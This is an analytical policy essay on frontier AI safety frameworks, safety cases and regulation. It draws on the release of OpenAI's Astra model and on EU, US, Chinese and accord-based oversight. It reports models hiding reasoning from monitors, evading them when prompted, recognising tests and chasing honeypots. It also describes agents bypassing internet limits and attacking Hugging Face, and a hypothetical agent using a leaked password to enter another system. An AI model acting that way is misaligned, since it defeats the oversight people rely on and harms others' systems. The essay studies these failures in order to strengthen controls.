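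An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment. The American companies have since allowed themselves exceptions that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to a passage quoted by the newsletter AiNews, although it promises to confirm first that the risk has changed. Google DeepMind has also said that following its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Like governments, each company fears slowing down alone, and a framework that binds only one company can't remove that fear.

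None of the three American companies lets an outsider make the decision. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. These arrangements can separate the people who build a model from the people who approve it, but both groups work for, or were chosen by, a company that needs to sell the model.

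### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On the night of 6 August, it concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of its work as an agent, and paused only the Astra activity that did not yet meet the new rules.

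That was less than the halt described in OpenAI's framework. The company could reply that "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra was Critical, and that the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified its safeguards. Both points are fair, but they show how little the clause requires. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement on 1 September. A company that chooses when to make the finding can avoid ever halting. Treating "cannot rule out" as "reached" would close this gap. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

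The evidence for the rating was strong, partly because a working attack is difficult to produce by luck. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

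It is harder to show that safeguards work. When testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, and Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent, but it explains why OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for misuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

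OpenAI also tested whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face and added honeypots, tempting targets that the model had no permission to touch. With its production safeguards off, Sol went after the honeypots in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, which matters because zero failures in n independent trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 ÷ n. After 100 clean tests the rate could be 3 percent, and a model that performs millions of tasks would misbehave often at that rate.

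OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and restricted its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, monitors can interrupt a task that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

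OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many serious warnings. The drop in warnings is less reassuring because a model that is better at hiding its reasoning would also receive fewer of them.

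OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group in its four main announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. Readers can see much of the evidence behind the release, but not what the group recommended or whether anyone disagreed.

### Safety cases

A framework triggers safeguards when a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing models as well as releasing them.

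Britain's AI Security Institute has helped write outlines for arguing that an AI model is safe. In the simplest type, the developer argues that a model is too weak to cause a particular harm and cites a series of tasks that the model fails. OpenAI could no longer make that argument about Astra and cyberattacks. In another type, the developer argues that safeguards would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm. The evidence comes from a red team, a group that plays the attacker by building a version of the model that tries to steal data. The developer then has to show that the red team brought out the model's full ability, that the safeguards will work as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

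Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model as a coding agent. Its main claim is that the agent will not seriously harm anyone else's systems. It argues that three layers of protection would each have to fail before such harm could happen:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within its permissions | It ignores honeypots in hundreds of tests | It behaves differently when it recognises a test |
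| The sandbox, an isolated computing environment, contains an agent that exceeds them | The company's strongest models fail to break out | An agent gets out |
| Monitors and staff stop an escaped agent in time | Staff stop simulated escapes before any damage | An agent evades the monitors, or does its damage first |

By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had reason to doubt all three claims. Astra could often tell that it was in a test, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to. An agent running on a different OpenAI model had bypassed the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. A reviewer would need an answer to each of these findings before accepting the case, though they don't prove that Astra was unsafe.

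The reviewer should also check how the claims combine. If each layer failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But a model that hid its intentions might pass the honeypot tests and evade the monitors for the same reason. If those two layers always failed together, the chance of all three failing would be one in a hundred, ten times higher.

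Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that began assessing OpenAI's models in November, is examining a similar set of claims, according to TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not reward subversion (covertly working against the developer), that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the others, because if monitors can't detect such reasoning, a record with no attempts may only mean that nobody noticed any.

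OpenAI now wants such documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal use or public release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, TheZvi supports the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants companies to treat an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That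 seems right, since a blocked attempt is evidence against the claim that the agent stays within its permissions.

### Who can stop a run or a release

Developers still do most of the safety testing of their own models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. At OpenAI, staff develop evaluations or adopt existing ones from elsewhere, and the Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of danger that the evaluations are based on.

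Stopping a training run starts with automated monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that can write its own attacks could therefore run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble.

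The September guidelines would reduce that delay by automatically pausing a run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. They would also give staff more ways to object before a run starts. According to 卜's Chinese account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee would write a report attacking the safety case, and the training team would have to answer it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist could then each veto the run. A senior leader would be accountable for the safety case, and this would count in performance reviews. TheZvi would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff so that it isn't concentrated among a few managers.

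Under OpenAI's published framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so the company's leaders could release a model against its recommendation unless the board intervened. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The advisory group "may" review the results, but the document does not require it to.

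Employees also need a way to raise concerns that their managers would rather not hear. Anthropic has promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide one for staff who work on serious risks. OpenAI's guidelines would let employees request the raw records of an incident, which would make it harder for a manager to play the incident down.

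Internal objections have stopped at least one release. In September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. Sam Altman called this a normal product decision, saying the model would not have been good for users. The episode is good evidence that staff can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they could stop a model that pleased customers and still endangered others.

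Outsiders can confirm only some of these arrangements. OpenAI has published its framework and guidelines, and anyone can see that it didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. The 30-minute rule is known only from the company's own description, and 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the September guidelines into practice. These documents don't show how often staff have paused a run, or whether a manager has ever overruled them.

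### How lessons return to design

Some dangers appear only when people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built to work on long tasks failed during a limited internal trial in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model against them and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though that is its own assessment.

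In response to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI extended monitoring to most uses of its frontier models and decided to train them without live internet access. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them where its agents were running.

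Tests also keep changing after a model is released. On 22 September, less than three weeks after Astra came out, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's safety documentation that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and added Astra's results on the new versions. Improving tests is good practice, but it means that a pass shows only that a model met the standards in use when it was tested.

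### Why companies should design safeguards

Developers know their systems better than any regulator does. The employees who discovered the failures in OpenAI's long-running model had its full records and could change its training. An official who saw only the finished product would probably have relied on the tests that had missed the failures.

Companies can also move faster than governments. OpenAI announced stronger security for Astra within a day of concluding that it might be Critical, without needing a new law. The EU, by contrast, has had to postpone its main duties for high-risk AI. The Carnegie Endowment's paper adds that when companies try out rules voluntarily, regulators can learn which ones work before making them compulsory.

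### Why companies should not set their own pass mark

Safety work costs money that a rival might not spend. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. A company with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore get about 83 percent as much of that work done. Stronger safeguards also interrupt paying customers' work. Each pressure is modest, but a company faces them at every release. Its safety framework may also let it relax its requirements if a competitor does.

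Companies also judge their own models. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024) that developers have not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds, and that nobody holds them accountable for wrongly rating a dangerous model as safe. She wrote mainly about Anthropic's first framework, and companies have since added more detail, but the accountability problem remains. She also warns that several models working together might cause a disaster that testing each one separately would not reveal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with one another, which makes her warning more convincing.

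OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems that it "cannot sufficiently safeguard". Similarly, before it releases a Critical model, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decided that Astra met this standard, but its framework sets no numerical limit on that risk.

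## How government demands and company design can be joined

OpenAI decided by itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough. A government that wanted a say in such decisions could set the required level of safety, prescribe the safeguards, or require companies to follow a proper process for choosing them. Most laws on frontier AI so far regulate the process. Food and chemical companies have worked under similar rules for decades.

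### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in. Suppose a government is worried that AI agents will break into other people's computers. It could write any of these rules:

| Kind of rule | Example for AI agents | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the method | Train agents without live internet access | Companies work in similar ways and the technology is stable |
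| Fixes the result | No agent may enter a system without permission | The government can measure the result cheaply |
| Fixes the management process | Work out how agents could escape, choose safeguards, test them and keep records | Neither of those conditions holds |

Frontier AI mostly belongs in the bottom row. Developers change their methods every few months, so a prescribed safeguard may soon be useless. Results are hard to measure because disasters are rare, and a year without one is only weak evidence that the following year will be safe. Chemical plants have the same problem. Coglianese and Lazer argue that in such industries the government should use what companies know about their own hazards.

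Under management-based regulation, a company must identify hazards, plan controls, monitor whether they work and correct them when they don't. It usually has to keep records that an inspector or auditor can read. Frontier safety frameworks already contain much of this, so a legislature can begin by making them compulsory and penalising companies that ignore their own.

### Leashes or guardrails

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the idea to AI. A roadside guardrail stays in one place and works without anyone watching it, which they think is the wrong model for a technology with so many uses. They prefer a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects people only while somebody holds the other end. (They use "guardrail" for fixed limits only. In the broader sense of a rule with someone to run it, a check and a consequence, a legally required leash is a guardrail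 too.)

One of their examples is a ban on using race as a variable in an AI model. The model can still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race. The ban might also stop developers from checking for discrimination. A duty to look for discrimination and correct it would cover discrimination through postcodes or any other variable.

Coglianese and Crum's argument for leashes is strongest for the wide variety of everyday AI products. It is weaker for frontier training, which only a few companies do, with broadly similar methods. A leash also works only if someone intervenes in time. OpenAI's procedure for serious alerts could let an agent run for about an hour, which is long enough to do a lot of damage. Coglianese and Crum accept that governments can combine leashes with fixed limits on well-understood dangers. For frontier AI, a few fixed limits seem essential, such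 as a ban on wide use of a model before outsiders have tested it.

### What happened in food and chemicals

American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight, touch and smell, none of which detects bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant lists what could go wrong at every stage, chooses the points where it can control the danger, sets a limit for each point, and records what it did when something exceeded the limit.

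In early results, the department found salmonella 10 to 60 percent less often than before, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that these are before-and-after comparisons, which don't rule out other causes. Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that also found fewer foodborne illnesses after the rules, and less toxic air pollution in states that made companies plan to prevent it.

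The evidence from the chemical industry is less clear. Damage claims fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but the main federal rule came halfway through that period, in 1992. Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions, though several neighbouring states without such a law also did better than the national average. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that the approach can help but isn't reliable enough to be the main way to protect the environment.

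Compliance was poor even where results improved. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. The department had inspectors in every plant who could tell whether it was following its plan, but they didn't have the expertise to judge the plan. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position.

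### Who writes, who checks and who punishes

Governments and companies have combined their work in several ways. The table shows who does what in each.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Legislators set duties, experts wrote the code, and companies write their own frameworks | The European Commission | The Commission, with fines |
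| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Companies, on topics set by law | State officials, mainly from published documents and incident reports | The state's attorney general |
| California's SB 813 (a bill) | Private bodies licensed by the state | The same private bodies | The private body, by withdrawing its certificate |
| China's filing system | Government regulators and a standards committee | The company or an assessor, then regulators | Regulators, who can keep a service off the market |
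| White House Accord | The companies | An internal team and an auditor hired by the company | Nobody outside the company |
| Embedded evaluators | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | The evaluator | Nobody, though an evaluator could leave |

### The EU's law and code

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

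A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a safety framework, applies it to each model and reports to the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

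The weak point is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote with finished AI systems in mind. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that an incident without physical damage might not have to be reported at all. The Commission's guidelines address this by counting serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its infrastructure as serious incidents, and the code has similar wording. The guidelines matter because the Commission is the only enforcer, but a company facing a large fine could still ask a court whether they interpret the Act too broadly.

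### American state laws

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the threshold, so publicity may deter these companies more than a single fine.

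New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers. A permanent office could build the expertise that meat inspectors didn't have.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. An auditor can ask for evidence that a company followed its framework, which a reader of the published version can't do. But AI capabilities can change a lot between audits. OpenAI's models reached both High and Critical in cybersecurity between February and September 2026, so an auditor who visited each January would not have learned of either until 2027.

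Two California bills would provide for private oversight of AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers. A certified developer would get some legal protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

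The policy analyst Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues for private verification. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he writes that frontier AI poses too many kinds of risk for one licensing body to handle, and that such a body would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure. Competing verifiers would avoid that concentration, but developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient one, and the state could withdraw that verifier's licence only after noticing the problem.

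### China's filing system

Before a Chinese company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration. Regulators can test the service themselves and order the company to suspend it.

The assessment includes numerical pass marks. A technical document issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 calls for at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. This rule about results is much easier to check than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

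The listed dangers range from threats to state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The test is easy to check partly because it measures what a chatbot says, but refusing questions is weak evidence that an agent wouldn't break into a power company's network. Since 2024 the Chinese government has published successive versions of a broader AI Safety Governance Framework, which also covers loss of control, but the framework is guidance rather than a condition for release.

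### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company will:

1. monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
2. give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds
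3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

The US AI accord is a form of management-based regulation, but it has no regulator. It has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

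CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December each company agreed with administration officials to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have to settle what the auditors will check. An auditor who helps to write the standards may later be reluctant to criticise them.

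The accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the necessary 60 Senate votes, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and the Democrats will have 56 and at least 250. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures with support in both parties, such as mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Those would give outsiders more information about whether companies were keeping to the accord, even if it stayed voluntary.

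### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with continuing access to the companies' models and records. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI said it would match the promise.

Testers who get a finished model for a few weeks can't see how it behaved during months of internal use. An embedded evaluator could read the alerts that staff dismissed and compare a safety case with the records behind it. An evaluator who learned of an escape when the company did, and had permission to call an official, could also shorten the first steps of the warning chain between governments.

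No law defines what an evaluator embedded in an AI company may see, publish or stop. The company could end the arrangement after a critical report. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to see the company's problems as its staff do, which is one reason nuclear regulators move their resident inspectors between plants. If a government agency assigned the evaluators, as Amodei's June plan proposes for testing before release, the company could no longer replace them.

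### What the companies would accept

Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five developers.

| Company | Power to hold back a model | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a release | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one option |
| OpenAI | Doesn't say whether the government's testing centre should have it | Independent audits, required by every state law |
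| Google | No general power to block; developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Annual audits by established firms |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | A regulator would license models and data centres | Testing as part of the licence |
| Meta | Rejects review before release | Doesn't mention audits |

Four of the five accept some kind of outside check, so a law requiring audits would meet less resistance than a law letting officials stop a release. Google's auditors would begin by examining whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with a weak process could pass.

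Meta's position differs most from the others. The company says that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead, and it offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials would see a model earlier under this plan than in a test before release, but they couldn't use what they learned to stop it. Meta nevertheless signed the White House Accord, which includes a promise of an outside auditor.

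### One requirement, from treaty to checklist

Suppose several countries set up a standards body like the one Trager proposes and agree that independent testers must examine every frontier model before it goes into wide use. The requirement would have to pass through four levels.

**The international standard** states the duty and its purpose. A technical annex, which a committee can change without a new agreement, lists the dangerous abilities to test for and the minimum conditions. One condition is that tests of AI agents last at least eight hours. Members without testers of their own use a shared facility. (Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest pooling test facilities in this way in the commentary that PYMNTS summarises.)

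National law determines whom the duty covers and what happens to a company that ignores it. One member country applies the duty to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its regulator approves testers, assigns them and pays them from a levy on the companies. The testers get 30 days with each model and send their report to the regulator and the company at the same time. The regulator can delay a release and impose fines.

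Company policy assigns the law's requirements to specific people. The head of safety, rather than the manager responsible for the launch date, handles the testers' access. If engineers train the model further after testing, the testers must repeat any tests that the change could affect.

**The release team** works from a checklist:

- The digital fingerprint of the model about to go out matches the one that the testers examined.
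- The testers had a version without safety refusals, as well as the version customers will use.
- They had the same tools that customers will have.
- They ran agent tests for at least eight hours.
- Somebody has fixed each serious finding, and the testers have confirmed the fix.
- The head of safety and the product lead have both signed, and either can refuse.

Customers will be able to leave the agent working for three days, so the testers run some tests for that long. The agent stays within its permissions for the first eight hours. On the second day it runs out of permitted ways to finish a task, finds a password in a log file and uses it to enter another system. More eight-hour tests would not have revealed this. OpenAI's long-running model failed in a similar way during an internal trial in 2026, after passing the earlier tests.

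The release stops that day because the team has an unresolved finding. Within a week the company changes its policy so that tests must last as long as the longest task a customer can set. The regulator, which has the same report, asks testers to repeat the experiment on models from two other developers, because the first failure might have come from a quirk in one company's training. A model from one of them also fails. A month later the regulator publishes guidance and sends its evidence to the international body. At its next meeting the technical committee replaces "eight hours" with "the longest task the developer allows".

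The change applies to every member without anyone renegotiating the duty to test, because the only number that needed changing was in the annex. If governments had put the eight-hour figure in the main agreement, every country might have had to approve the correction.

The same chain could also satisfy every written rule and achieve nothing. For example, the international standard might require "independent" testers, and a national law might count any tester the developer doesn't own as independent. The company then hires a consultancy that depends on it for most of its income. The release team gives the consultants the public version of the model for two days and records the requirement as met. No single level has obviously broken its instructions, so each level needs to check whether the one below it is serving the purpose of the rule.

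### Demands too vague to test

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and a company needs such details to fix a fault.

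An executive order that month had called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Ball complained in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. The White House then decided to keep the framework secret. Smaller developers objected, Nolan (2026) reported in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

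Officials have a reasonable defence for keeping the tests secret, since publishing them could teach attackers what to look for and let companies train models to pass. De Mooy (2026) answers this well in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The US government has long published the encryption strength at which a product needs review under export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Under an AI framework, it could likewise publish which abilities trigger a review, how long the review lasts and what outcomes are possible. Rasser would go further and create a review agency by law, with emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence and political pressure.

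A requirement can also be untestable because it depends on something that doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of OpenAI's June blueprint, which lists obligations that have to be met in sequence but doesn't state their prerequisites. For example, a regulator can't usefully compare two companies' safety reports until both use the same tests.

### Paperwork without effect

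Management-based rules can produce excellent documents without improving safety much. Massachusetts required companies to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals but didn't require them to follow the plans. Even when a law requires both, a company may build its plan around the measures that cost it least. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company can most easily leave out the hazards that its staff know about but no inspector would find.

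The best remedy is to check results as well as plans. The Department of Agriculture tested meat for salmonella and *E. coli* in addition to checking the plants' paperwork. An AI regulator could place honeypots in a company's internal systems without telling the staff, then see whether AI agents touched them and whether the monitors noticed. The regulator would learn more from this test than from a description of the monitors.

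Such tests need clear legal authority. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't enforce its salmonella limit, partly because the bacteria might have been on the meat before it reached the plant. A company that adapts somebody else's open-weight model could argue that the model already had the dangerous ability when the company downloaded it. A law should therefore specify whether the original developer or the company that adapted the model is responsible.

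### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

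Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Anthropic's plan is closer to the one that worked. Google prefers established audit firms because they have reputations to protect, but Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to protect when it approved the accounts of both Enron and WorldCom. AB 1405's register would help identify bad auditors, though it wouldn't change who pays them.

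A practical objection is that few people can audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. Assigning auditors at random does little if only three groups are qualified. Governments could start by paying auditors directly and rechecking some of their work, neither of which requires a large pool, and move to random assignment once more groups are qualified.

### Rules that copy one company

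Legislators who need a standard quickly may borrow one from a leading developer, with the advantage that it has already been tried. But a law that copied OpenAI's definition of severe harm would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Rivals would also have to reorganise their work around a process that suited OpenAI. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Cohere and other competitors have pushed back against the leading companies' proposals.

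Guidance can become a fixed requirement in the same way. Regulators often keep binding rules general and put the detail in voluntary guidelines, but companies may treat the guidelines as compulsory because that is the safest way to avoid trouble. The EU's code could have this effect. A developer with a better method than the one in the code would have to persuade the Commission, and many would find it easier to sign the code.

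One reply is to regulate the company rather than a particular kind of model. A proposal co-written by Ball and published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would apply to large developers as organisations, so the law wouldn't need rewriting whenever they changed how they built models. Regulators would still need a way to tell whether the developers' safety work was keeping up. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have developers report confidentially to the federal government on how far AI was automating their research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change. Officials could then see that a standard was going out of date before the next scheduled review.

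The government would learn from quarterly reports when to revise a rule, but companies that had built their safety work around the old version would resist paying to change that work. Legislators could reduce that resistance by setting revision dates in advance and letting a company use a different method if independent testers found it at least as safe.

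## What would count as success or failure

If legislators set a date for revising a rule, they will need to know by then whether the rule is working. People use that word for at least four different achievements:

1. Governments have adopted the rule.
2. Companies obey it.
3. Companies behave differently because of it.
4. AI does less harm.

A guardrail can achieve any of these and still fail at the next. Suppose several countries agree that outside testers must examine every frontier model before its release. All of them might pass the law, but some might never hire anyone to enforce it. In the others, companies might admit the testers but ignore their report and release the model unchanged. Or companies might fix every fault the testers found, but serious harm could still come from agents running inside the companies before release, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

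Even counting adopted rules takes some care. Schwab and colleagues counted a provision as an evaluation duty only if it specified both who had to do the measuring or checking and what they had to measure or check. A law that required a yearly audit without specifying what the auditor should examine did not qualify.

Compliance is often difficult to verify. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of what becomes of AI policy commitments, cites a review of 45 US federal AI requirements. Using public records, the reviewers could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, since some agencies may have complied without publishing evidence, but a foreign government would have only the same records to check.

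Companies can also comply only on paper. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) argues that companies traditionally show compliance before they deploy an AI system, through disclosures and documents that nobody then compares with how people use the system. A company could pass all those checks and later give its agents new tools that no document mentions.

### Compared with what

Each claim of success also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the guardrail. Suppose outsiders tested 60 percent of frontier models in the member countries before the agreement and 90 percent two years later, while the share in other countries rose from 60 to 80 percent. If the share would have risen equally in both groups without the agreement, the agreement added 10 percentage points, and the other 20 would have happened anyway.

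Comparing countries that join an agreement with those that don't can be misleading for frontier AI, because the few leading developers sell in most countries. If developers extend the required testing to all their models, countries outside the agreement benefit too, and the comparison makes the agreement look useless. Governments could get better evidence by starting the rule on different dates in different countries, or by comparing developers just above a legal threshold with those just below it. A regulator could also choose at random which models get a longer examination, much as researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random. With so few developers, any of these estimates would still be rough.

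A guardrail can succeed even if total harm rises. If incidents go from 10 to 15 a year while people use agents three times as much, the rate per task has halved. Incidents can also fall while a guardrail is failing, since software companies may have fixed the flaws that agents had been exploiting.

### What international bodies count as success

Golpayegani and colleagues looked for ideas of "AI success" in 13 documents from European and international bodies. A legal researcher read six of the documents and marked 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. Software then grouped the sentences of all 13 documents by subject, and two members of the team named the groups. This produced 100 topics from the EU's documents and 58 from the others, with 26 in common. Together, the two methods gave 157 concepts, which the researchers sorted into ten themes under four headings: technical issues,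 uses, risks and harms, and governance.

The bodies broadly agree that AI can be trustworthy and that it will bring economic and social benefits if protections are in place. They differ on whether companies should regulate themselves. The EU's documents shifted over time from ethical principles towards compliance and enforcement, and accountability became less prominent. The recent ones contain little about AI's effect on the environment.

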